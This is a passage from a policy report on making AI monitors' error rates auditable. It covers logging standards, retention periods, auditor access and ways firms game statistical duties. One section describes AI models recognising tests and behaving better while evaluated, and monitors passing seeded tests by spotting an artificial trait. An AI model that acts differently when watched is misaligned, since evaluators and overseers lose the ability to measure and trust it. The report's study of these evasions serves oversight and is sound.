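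Neither appears to have been published by early December 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), reports that a 12-week ballot on the draft of EN 18229-1 opened on 28 May. A catalogue entry for the draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. That would leave providers of new Annex III systems about six months before their logging duties apply.

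ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. According to Smith, it had reached its final draft by June 2026, and ISO/IEC's listing, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still showed it at that stage in early December. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but the year is an expected date and doesn't mean the standard has been published.

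Only part of each draft is free to read. The free sample of the European draft stops partway through its first table and shows the later clauses only as headings. The sample of the November 2025 international draft stops in clause 6, before the detailed rules on what to log. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are made.

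The readable part of the European draft requires providers to base a system's level of traceability on the hazardous situations they have identified. It defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't happen, such as an alarm that fails to go off, and it mentions changes in prediction accuracy. The headings that follow include "Continual reassessment of events to log" and "Events for post-market monitoring". According to a summary of an earlier version in *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, providers use risk management to identify the appropriate events.

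Under the draft's own test for traceability, the logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system operated in conformity with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The claims agent could pass this test in a month when 15% of its refusals were wrong, because it would be the approved version doing the job it was sold for. A duty to make error rates recomputable would therefore add a requirement that the test doesn't include.

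The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), also bases the choice of events to log on risk. It leaves the structure of the logging component open and offers a data model only as an example. The provider must explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which to log, and must specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory.

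The contents list groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The operation triggers cover software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. The automated monitoring triggers cover attacks, bias, drift and inputs outside the system's intended domain. Logging each request and its outcome would provide much of the minimum record, whereas logging only when something looks unusual would again produce a log of alarms.

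VDE's summary of the clause on what to log mentions error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, escalation, recovery, time stamps and component identifiers. These are useful for finding software faults, but a wrongful refusal may produce no error code, because every component can work as designed while the agent reads the weather record, finds no storm and writes a refusal letter.

ISO/IEC has a good reason for not specifying which events to log. According to its introduction, developers often don't know what is important to log until a system is running, and relevance can change over time. But the nine fields depend on the calculation, not on the kind of harm, so a rule can require them without specifying the rest of the log. It can also leave the data format open, as long as the firm supplies a description that lets an outsider read the file.

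### A limit for clocks that names no clock

EU financial law has a precedent for this kind of requirement. To reconstruct a sequence of trades, a supervisor has to compare records from many firms, so the law limits how far each firm's clock may differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574 set these limits for firms that trade on a venue:

| Type of trading | Largest permitted difference from UTC | Time stamps at least as fine as |
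|---|---|---|
| High-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Trading by voice | 1 second | 1 second |
| Most other trading | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |

Under the 2017 rules, a trading venue's own limit was 100 microseconds or one millisecond, depending on how quickly its system processed orders. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155 has since replaced those rules, so a drafter should take the figures in force from it.

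The 2017 regulation specified the reference time but not the equipment. A firm could use a satellite receiver, a signal from a timing laboratory or something better developed later. The firm had to be able to show that its time stamps were traceable to UTC, identify the exact point at which its system applied them, and review the arrangement at least once a year. The limits on clock error were stricter for faster trading, where a small error can reverse the apparent order of events.

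A drafter can derive a similar limit for AI logs. If two clocks may each differ from UTC by up to d, they may differ from each other by up to 2d, so an outsider can be sure which of two events came first only if the recorded times are more than 2d apart. Suppose the monitor's log has an alarm at 10:42:07 and the mail server's log shows the refusal letter leaving at 10:42:09. If the rule lets each clock differ from UTC by one second, the letter may have left at the same moment as the alarm, but a limit of a tenth of a second would establish that the alarm came first.

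Timestamps accurate to one second are enough for an insurer that posts its letters in the evening, but an agent that makes payments within milliseconds needs a much tighter limit. The ISO/IEC draft requires only that accuracy be "as appropriate" to the event and the system's purpose, and that the provider justify its choice. That makes sense for a general standard, but a rule for one sector can set a numerical limit.

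### Whether the records can support a legal finding

Even complete logs may not answer a legal question. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record can establish certain facts only if it classifies events in the categories the law uses and shows the relation between them on which the finding depends. For example, a log may show that an agent sent a file, but not that the file contained protected data or that the recipient was outside the company.

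One of Janssen's examples is whether a person was able to intervene. For the claims agent, the log might contain an alarm, a handler's name and a letter sent two seconds later. To find that the handler could have stopped the letter, a court would also need to know whether the handler had the authority to stop it and how long the refusal was on hold. Protecting the log against tampering wouldn't help, because this information was never recorded.

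Relations between actions matter especially for agents that take many steps. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that reading a database and sending an email may each be harmless, while reading confidential data and then emailing them to an outsider is a breach. If the insurer's fraud agent reads a customer's bank statements and another agent writes to a repair firm, separate logs of these two permitted actions can't show whether bank data went into the letter.

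Some evidence suggests that people could easily overestimate what their logs prove. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested simple ways of judging whether records are enough to establish who acted, with what authority and on what basis. Treating a record as sufficient because a trace existed overstated the evidence in 75% of 64 cases. A method that checked each property separately never overstated the evidence, but its average accuracy was only 56%. The cases were synthetic, and fixed rules rather than human experts supplied the correct answers, so the 75% is weak evidence of how often real firms' logs fall short.

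Janssen's criterion excludes statistical properties of a system's behaviour, such as a miss rate, so the objection doesn't defeat a duty to make error rates recomputable. It does apply to the individual findings used to calculate the rate, because each one classifies a particular refusal as wrongful or not. To address this, the minimum record includes the reviewer's finding, in the rule's own terms, and a case number that links it to the refusal. An outsider who doubts the finding still needs the claim file to check it.

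A drafter who also wants to use the log to settle individual disputes has to add fields for that purpose. For the claims agent, these might be the handler's authority, the time available to intervene, and links between the seven agents' steps. It would be wise to choose a few questions that such disputes raise and test whether people can answer them from sample records. Janssen has designed such an experiment, in which expert panels receive different types of record, but the July 2026 paper reports no results. Even a record with all the right fields can be false or incomplete, as Janssen acknowledges.

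### Personal data in the logs

Logging also creates a privacy risk. A monitor meant to protect customers may leave behind a large collection of their bank details, addresses and family circumstances. Employees can misuse this data and attackers can steal it, and both have more reason to do so when the log is more complete.

An outsider can recompute the miss rate from the scores, versions, probabilities and findings in the minimum record without knowing any customer's name. The outsider needs the claim files only to check the findings. In the example, handlers reviewed 640 flagged cases and 936 unflagged ones, so the outsider would need access to at most 1,576 of the 10,000 files, and could check a random selection of those. The insurer can keep the files in a separate system and have someone outside the monitoring team hold the key that links them to the case numbers.

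These records would usually still count as personal data under EU law, because the insurer could link them back to customers. An exact time stamp can also identify somebody whose letter carries the same date and time, so an outsider's copy might show only the day where the order of events doesn't matter. Handlers have privacy interests too, and a staff code can usually replace a name.

The ISO/IEC draft allows for de-identification, which removes the association between data and the person they concern. If the insurer also deleted the key that could restore this link, the log would be safer, but nobody could check whether a refusal recorded as justified really was. How long to keep the key is therefore a separate question from how long to keep the scores.

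Separation works less well for a general AI assistant. An outsider can't judge whether a conversation was harmful without reading it, and removing names may not hide who was speaking. The assistant's provider could keep the nine fields for all traffic but keep the text only for flagged and randomly sampled conversations, which a small, supervised group of reviewers would read. Strangers would still read some private conversations. A legislature that wants a miss rate measured from real traffic has to accept that or rely more on seeded tests.

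## Setting retention periods and auditor access

An outsider can recompute a miss rate from the nine fields only if the firm still has the records and the outsider is allowed to see them. A rule therefore has to specify how long the firm must keep the records and who can demand them.

### Six months for logs, ten years for paperwork

The EU AI Act sets very different retention periods for logs and documents. Articles 19 and 26(6), in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, require both providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can override that minimum.

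Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, quality management documents and declaration of conformity for ten years after the system reaches the market. Five years after a credit-scoring system goes on sale, a supervisor can therefore still read the monitoring plan and see how the provider promised to measure the system's errors, but the logs from the first years may already have been deleted.

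Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules keep the logs and technical documentation as part of their records under financial services law. The Act doesn't repeat the six-month minimum for them, so the retention period depends on that law. If the institution is a deployer, complying with its governance rules also counts as meeting the Act's duty to monitor the system in use.

### How a fixed period can defeat a statistical duty

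Suppose a software company runs a model that predicts whether a borrower will default within 12 months. The company is not a financial institution, and it deletes its logs after six months. In early January the model scores 10,000 new loans and predicts 200 defaults, but 300 borrowers will default. If default means being 90 days behind on payments, nobody can default in the first three months. If the defaults are spread evenly over the remaining nine months, 100 will have occurred by the end of June, when the company deletes the scores.

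At that point the company has seen half the defaults it predicted for the year, so the model's predictions may seem too high, although they underestimate the risk by a third. When the other 200 defaults occur, the company can no longer match them to scores.

A supervisor could argue that six months is not an "appropriate" period for keeping logs of a 12-month prediction. The company could answer that the model's purpose is to help lenders decide on loans, and that the logs have served this purpose within weeks. It also has a reason to delete early, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids firms to keep personal data longer than necessary. The German blog datenschutz-notizen points out that the six-month minimum gives firms a clear justification for keeping logs that long. After that, firms have to justify keeping the logs themselves, so a cautious lawyer may advise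 deleting them at six months.

### A period that follows the outcome

A drafter can avoid this argument by deriving the period from what the check requires:

retention period = time until the outcome is known + audit cycle + time allowed for challenge.

The audit cycle includes the longest wait for the next audit and the time the audit takes. The last part of the retention period gives the firm time to dispute the result, or the regulator time to order a second audit, while the evidence still exists.

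For the credit model, suppose an auditor examines all outcomes known by 30 June each year and takes three months to do so. The firm and the regulator then have six months to challenge the result. If the firm grants a loan on 1 July 2028, its 12-month outcome is known on 1 July 2029, one day too late for that year's audit. The loan enters the next audit, which covers outcomes known by 30 June 2030 and ends on 30 September. The challenge period runs until 31 March 2031. The firm must therefore keep the loan's record for 12 + 12 + 3 + 6 = 33 months.

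Under the same timetable, the claims agent's records would have to last 23 months, even if handlers re-decide their sample within two months, so a six-month retention period would be too short here too. More frequent audits shorten the period required. With quarterly audits that take one month each, the credit model's records would have to last only 22 months.

Some outcomes, such as the discovery of a software flaw, have no natural deadline. For these, a rule could set the initial retention period to the time within which 95% of past discoveries occurred, although that figure leaves out flaws nobody has found yet. The rule should also require firms to keep any record still in dispute when the period ends. No retention period helps with rejected loan applicants, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid.

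### Keeping less without spoiling the statistics

A firm doesn't have to keep every record for the whole period. The table shows three ways to reduce the data, using the invented month of 10,000 claims decisions.

| Method | Effect | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a random 10% of the cases without an alarm | 936 records instead of 9,360 | Precision, and most of the evidence about small groups |
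| Keep every alarm | All 640 records stay | Privacy, because most of the alarms were false |
| Remove identifiers early | Scores stay, names go | The link to later outcomes, and the means to check a finding |

The first two methods together leave 1,576 records, 84% fewer than before. The insurer also has to keep each record's chance of selection and a count of all its decisions. It should select the records at random when the agent makes each decision, so that nobody can choose them after learning how the cases turned out. In the EU, it can delete the other logs only after the six-month minimum.

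The precision the insurer loses by deleting records depends on how it learns the true answers. If handlers have to re-decide cases, unreviewed records add little to the estimate of the miss rate, so deleting them loses little precision. Loan defaults become known without a review, so every deleted record is a lost observation. If the claims agent's errors became known in the same way, complete records would show all 50 misses and a miss rate of exactly 25%. A 10% sample would contain about five misses, which puts the upper 95% bound at 41%. Doubling the sample would lower the bound only to about 36%.

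Small groups need a higher sampling rate. If 200 of the decisions concern claims in a rarely used language, a 10% sample keeps only about 20 of them, so the insurer might keep all 200.

Keeping every alarm harms privacy, because when a fraud monitor raises a false alarm, the record describes an innocent customer as a suspect. Once handlers have cleared these cases, the insurer can keep a random sample of the records and delete the rest. The AI assistant in the earlier example produced 99,999 false alarms a month, and a 1% sample would be enough to study them.

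To check the credit model, the lender has to match each default to a score from a year before, which is impossible if it removes the names too early. It can still remove the names immediately if it keeps a separate key to them until the outcome is known. It can then destroy the key for most cases, but it should keep the key for a random subset chosen by the auditor until the challenge period ends, so that the auditor can check those outcomes against the loan files.

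The GDPR still applies to all of this, because Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves it in force. A retention period set in law would help firms justify keeping the data. It would also protect the statistics from selective deletion, because people generally can't demand erasure of data that a law requires a firm to keep. If a monitor missed 50 of 200 wrongful decisions, and 20 of the 50 customers affected had their records erased, the calculated miss rate would fall from 25% to 17%. In return, the law should forbid firms to use these records for anything else, such as pricing or marketing.

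### What the SEC learned from write-once storage

Retaining records does little good if the firm can secretly change them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first required a specific technique to prevent this, and later let firms meet a required result instead. From 1997, its Rule 17a-4 required broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many").

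The SEC intended the rule to be technology-neutral but wrote it with optical disks in mind. It had to clarify in 2003 that a combination of hardware and software could also comply, and in 2019 that software alone could.

The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the agency then changed the rule because some firms ran WORM systems only to satisfy the regulator. Their business systems were easy to search and changed with every transaction, while the WORM copies were static snapshots. Even the SEC's examiners usually worked with records from the business systems and asked for the WORM copies only if they suspected alteration.

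Since the amendment, a broker-dealer can keep using WORM or choose a system that can recreate the original of any record that somebody modifies or deletes. For the whole retention period, the second kind of system must keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail that contains:

- every modification and deletion
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record
- the identity of the person who did it, if a person did
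- any other information needed to authenticate the record and recreate the original

Several commenters wanted a looser rule. Trade associations had petitioned in 2017 for a rule like the US derivatives regulator's, which requires "appropriate systems and controls". One commenter objected that the audit trail was itself a technology requirement and would hinder innovation. The SEC replied that the audit trail requirement sets a "specific and testable outcome" without prescribing how to configure the system, whereas the looser wording might add nothing to firms' existing duties. This answer is convincing because an examiner can have the firm alter a test record and then ask for the original, but has no equally simple way to test whether controls are "appropriate".

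Other objections led the SEC to change its proposal. A commenter noted that systems often record an identifier instead of a name, so the final rule accepts identifiers. The commenter also noted that programs make many of the changes, so the rule covers automated actions. Others doubted they could reproduce every interim version of a record. The SEC removed that reference and explained that the trail applies only to the final records its rules require. For example, a list of trades may change all day, but the firm needs a trail only for the daily record.

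The SEC also attached conditions that make the records usable:

- The system must automatically verify that its processes for storing and retaining records are complete and accurate.
- It must have a backup, or other redundancy that is at least as good.
- It must be able to produce records both in a form people can read and in a common electronic format. One commenter called this double requirement burdensome, but the SEC pointed out that examiners can't easily search a printout of a huge spreadsheet.
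- An executive officer or an outside party must undertake to provide the records to regulators. A cloud company that holds them can instead promise to facilitate access and not to impede it.

An AI monitoring rule could adopt most of this. If somebody at the insurer changed four of the five misses in its sample from "wrong" to "right", the estimated miss rate would fall from 25% to about 6%. An audit trail would show the four changes, who made them and when, and the auditor could ask why, but the trail wouldn't show that a finding was false when it was first recorded.

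The rule would need one adjustment for personal data, because a system that can recreate every original can also restore names that the insurer removed on schedule. The trail should record that the insurer removed names, but not what the names were.

### Who may recompute the figures

Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a national authority can send a provider a reasoned request for all the information needed to show that its high-risk system complies. It can also demand access to the logs the provider controls. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there whom the authority can ask instead. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. Article 74, in its original 2024 wording, adds full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. Authorities can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved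 insufficient.

These powers cover most of what the authority needs for a recalculation. However, the right to logs applies only to automatically generated ones, so the authority has to rely on its broader right to information about compliance to get reviewers' findings and selection probabilities. Different companies may also hold the scores and the outcomes, so the authority may have to join the two sets of records itself. A sector-specific rule could require the firms to supply a single joined file.

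An auditor can recalculate the rate from such a file in minutes, but checking the findings behind it takes much longer. The auditor should concentrate on the 931 unflagged cases that the insurer's handlers marked as right, because each error overlooked there counts as ten in the estimate. If nine of those findings were wrong, the estimated miss rate would rise from 25% to 48%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the nine, the auditor would have to re-decide about 260 of the cases.

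### Auditors under the White House Accord

In the United States, six AI companies have promised to let outsiders check their controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of the accord of 29 September 2026. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them, and a committee of independent board members should oversee everyone involved. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

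In early December, the companies agreed on deadlines, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

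The auditors will therefore be in place up to a month before the standards they might use, but the content of those standards matters more than the date. An auditor can recompute a company's result if its standards state a miss rate, a confidence level and the records it will keep. If the company promises only "appropriate monitoring", the auditor can confirm little more than that some monitoring takes place.

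The auditor's role is also unclear. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the accord, however, the auditor is to assess whether the company's controls work. An auditor that took over part of the monitoring would later have to assess its own work.

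Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

A monitoring rule could apply to auditors the conditions that Article 31 of the EU AI Act sets for the bodies that certify some high-risk systems. These bodies must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The bodies and their assessment staff may not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement.

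### What outside evaluators may publish

Two of the signatories had already begun giving evaluators deeper access. In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in assessing these models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

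Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that important evidence is missing but can't weigh it themselves.

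It matters that the company has no veto, because a veto would let it suppress disagreements like the one in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

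In November, OpenAI announced comparable terms for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Confidentiality is less of an obstacle for a statistical duty than for a broad judgement about risk, because an auditor can publish the counts of alarms and misses, the sample sizes and the confidence bounds without revealing how the model works. A rule could therefore forbid the firm to redact those figures but let it withhold personal data, trade secrets and details that would help attackers evade the monitor. The rule could also let the firm delay publication briefly, for example by 30 days, to fix a weakness before others learn of it.

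Auditors need more than access to produce reliable results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reports. A regulator can test repeatability by giving the same log to a second auditor, who should calculate the same miss rate. If the two auditors disagree after re-deciding the same files, the rule probably needs a clearer definition of a wrongful refusal.

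## How statistical duties are gamed or ignored, and how that shows

Two auditors can calculate the same miss rate from the same log and both be misled about the monitor. The firm may have kept its worst system out of the log by deciding that the law doesn't cover it, or chosen test cases that the monitor was bound to catch. Firms and public bodies have done similar things under older rules, and often continued until somebody compared the official figures with separate evidence.

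### Deciding that the law does not apply

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote to have an independent auditor examine the tools for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law also prescribes the statistic, an "impact ratio", which is each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected at the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no minimum.

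For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the required documents in autumn 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, so they may have missed some documents, but a job applicant would probably miss those too.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover only one of two employers that use identical software, and an outsider can't see how much weight each gives to the score. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. A missing audit may mean that the employer ignored the law or that it had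 no tool the law covers. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find offenders. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to gain it, and had not received a significant number of complaints. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found a likely reason for the lack of complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least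 17 potential problems in the same set.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It also has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Better enforcement will help, but investigators will still have to find out how each employer uses its scores before they can tell whether the law applies.

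A drafter can avoid much of this by basing the rule's scope on the system's task. A rule on wrongful refusals could cover every AI system that proposes to refuse a claim, however much weight the handlers give its proposal. Each licensed insurer would then have to file either its error rates or a signed statement that it uses no such system. The regulator already has a list of licensed insurers, so it could see at once which had filed nothing, and it could check a random sample of the signed statements.

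The filings should go to a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. New York has no such register, and they spent hundreds of hours looking for audits on employers' websites. They also noticed employers or auditors posting new audits at the old audits' web addresses, which erased the earlier results. For 25 audit reports from 2023, they found only 13 successors from 2024.

### Behaving well only under test

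Volkswagen sold certain diesel cars that met a numerical emissions limit only during laboratory tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only while the test lasted. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US standard. The company admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles, according to a Congressional Research Service note by Yacobucci (2015).

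DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, analysed emissions from cars in use in 2014 and raised the questions that led regulators to Volkswagen's software. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, because the cars would have passed all of them.

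Polluters can get a similar result without any software if they know when somebody is measuring. Some US air-quality stations collect data only once every six days, on a predictable schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found significantly worse air on unmonitored days. The difference came from short-term reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city risked breaching the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

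The average difference was small, at 1.6% from 2001 to 2013, according to an article reposted on Slashdot. The article also reports that where the authorities retired a station, pollution on its former monitoring days promptly rose to the level of the other days, which supports the explanation.

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, also linked intermittent monitoring to underreported pollution. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), soot levels were 9% higher when stations on a three-day schedule were off. Nearly 36% of the intermittent sites had worse air on average when they were offline, so most sites did not show the pattern. Soot also rose by about 4% when some daily stations went down. Somebody may have timed the outages to avoid recording high pollution, or the conditions that raise pollution may also disrupt the equipment. A rule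 for AI monitors can count harm during outages as missed, whatever their cause, just as it would for any other gap in coverage.

An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had replayed a test in which an AI model had attacked a real software project. In the replays, newer models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. The lower attack rate may therefore reflect better behaviour, recognition of the test, or both.

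An agent that recognises tests can distort a seeded test if the tester puts it into a tempting situation to see whether it misbehaves and whether the monitor notices. If the seed is instead a finished case, such as a wrongful refusal that the tester wrote, the agent cannot change its behaviour. Suppose an agent would misuse customer data in 5% of tempting situations in real use. In 1,000 staged situations, it recognises 80% as tests and behaves well in all of those. The tester then sees about ten violations instead of 50 and reports a rate of 1%. Even if the monitor catches all ten, the upper 95% confidence bound on its miss rate is 26%.

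A monitor can also do well on seeded cases by detecting an artificial trait that many of them share. Suppose 240 of 300 seeded refusals involve round sums of money, and the monitor flags all 240 but misses 18 of the other 60. Its measured miss rate is 6%, which passes the 300-case test for a 10% limit, but it misses 30% of real cases without the trait.

Two comparisons can reveal such faults. For frequent events, the firm can compare the miss rate on seeds with the miss rate from random reviews of real decisions. A large gap suggests that the seeds are too easy. The firm can also ask a separate AI model to tell 100 seeds from 100 real cases. If the model sorts 130 of the 200 correctly, luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the tester needs better seeds. Counting how often the agent mentions being tested takes less work but gives weaker evidence, since an agent may recognise a test without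 writing that down.

### Choosing the measure

A firm that doesn't like its result can withhold it. *Null Compliance* reports 386 impact ratios from posted audits, of which only nine were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level, and several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. Unfavourable results did sometimes appear. Gerchick and colleagues later examined a larger collection of 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them.

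Withholding a bad result can be rational, because the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a bad ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. A rule for AI monitors could require the auditor to register each audit with the regulator before starting it and to send the result directly to the regulator. It could also waive the fine for a firm that honestly reports a first failure, while still requiring the firm to correct the monitor, so that reporting a failure costs less than hiding it.

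A firm can also influence its audit result through the choice of data. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the audit reports they collected used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. Some of these audits generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores put about half of every large group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the hiring tool does. The city also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

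Missing data can hide a poor result as well. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. If x applicants are unknown, and a group has A known applicants of whom the tool selected S, the group's true selection rate lies between

S / (A + x) and (S + x) / (A + x).

Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group and half of those in the most selected group, so the ratio of the selection rates is 0.9. If the group of another 40 applicants is unknown, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check this way might be below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the unknown applicants belong to one group. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28%. A monitoring rule can require the firm to publish such a range for cases its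 reviewers could not decide.

A firm can also calculate many statistics and report only the most favorable. Suppose an insurer tries four definitions of a wrongful refusal on five groups of claims, giving 20 miss rates. If the true rate is exactly 10% for each, a single test has at most a 5% chance of passing the monitor. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. Real definitions overlap, so the chance would be lower, but choosing after seeing the results still improves the insurer's odds considerably. The signs are a definition that changes from quarter to quarter, or a result that disappears under another reasonable definition. An auditor with the full log can calculate and publish the miss rates under several definitions.

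The choice of judge matters even when the definition is fixed. Dussert cites research in which AI models assessing job applications favoured those written by a model of their own family, with a measured bias of 67% to 82% across models. The research did not concern monitoring, but an insurer could easily run its agent, monitor and automated judge on the same underlying model, and all three might then overlook the same errors.

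The table uses the invented month introduced at the start, in which the monitor caught 150 wrong decisions and missed 50. Both judges recognise 80% of the wrong decisions overall.

| | Wrong decisions caught by the monitor | Wrong decisions missed by the monitor | Calculated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| Found by a judge whose errors are unrelated to the monitor's | 120 | 40 | 25% |
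| Found by a judge with the monitor's blind spots | 148 | 12 | 7.5% |

A general accuracy requirement for the judge would therefore not protect the estimate. The rule should require the firm to measure the judge's accuracy separately on decisions the monitor didn't flag, by comparing its findings with those of experienced people. Using a model from another developer may help, but two models can learn the same mistakes from similar training data, so the firm would still need to measure the judge's accuracy.

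### Meeting the number and missing the purpose

New Zealand's leaky buildings are a well-known failure of performance-based regulation. The country's building code, adopted in the early 1990s, required walls and roofs to keep out water that could cause damage, but let builders choose how. Many built homes with flat, plaster-like cladding, narrow eaves or none, and untreated timber framing. Local councils or private certifiers approved the homes, but water got behind the cladding and rotted the timber. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

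Peter May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, attributes the failure to weak accountability. The new system gave builders and certifiers more freedom without ensuring that anyone would answer for the results. Under a prescriptive code, an inspector can compare a wall with a drawing, but the New Zealand code required inspectors to predict whether an unfamiliar type of wall would stay dry for many years. By the time anyone knew, the company that built it might no longer exist.

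The approvals were the official sign of success, even though damp timber inside the walls showed failure. A drafter can require a measurement that reveals a problem before the final harm, such as a moisture reading. The drafter can also name a party that will still exist and be able to pay when the harm appears. For the claims agent, the insurer is a better choice than a small software supplier.

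A precise number would have improved New Zealand's loose code, but a firm can meet a precise number and still leave its customers no better off. Suppose the insurer's agent stops refusing 200 doubtful claims a month and instead asks those customers for more documents. If half of them give up, 100 people a month receive no money, but none of their cases counts as a refusal, and the monitor's miss rate for refusals may improve. The sign would be a rise in abandoned claims. The rule could close this gap by counting any claim unpaid after 60 days as a refusal, unless the customer withdrew it after learning that the policy doesn't cover the loss.

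### Weighing the remedies

Blind tests supplied by the regulator deal with several of these problems. The regulator writes the cases, submits them through the insurer's ordinary channels and knows the right answers, so the insurer can't choose easy seeds or a lenient judge. The main difficulty is writing enough cases. To give 40 insurers a 300-case test every quarter, the regulator would need 48,000 cases a year. At 15 minutes each, writing them would take 12,000 hours, or about seven full-time staff. The regulator could send the same cases to several insurers, but those that share a software supplier might soon recognise them. An annual test, with the firms' own figures in between, seems more realistic.

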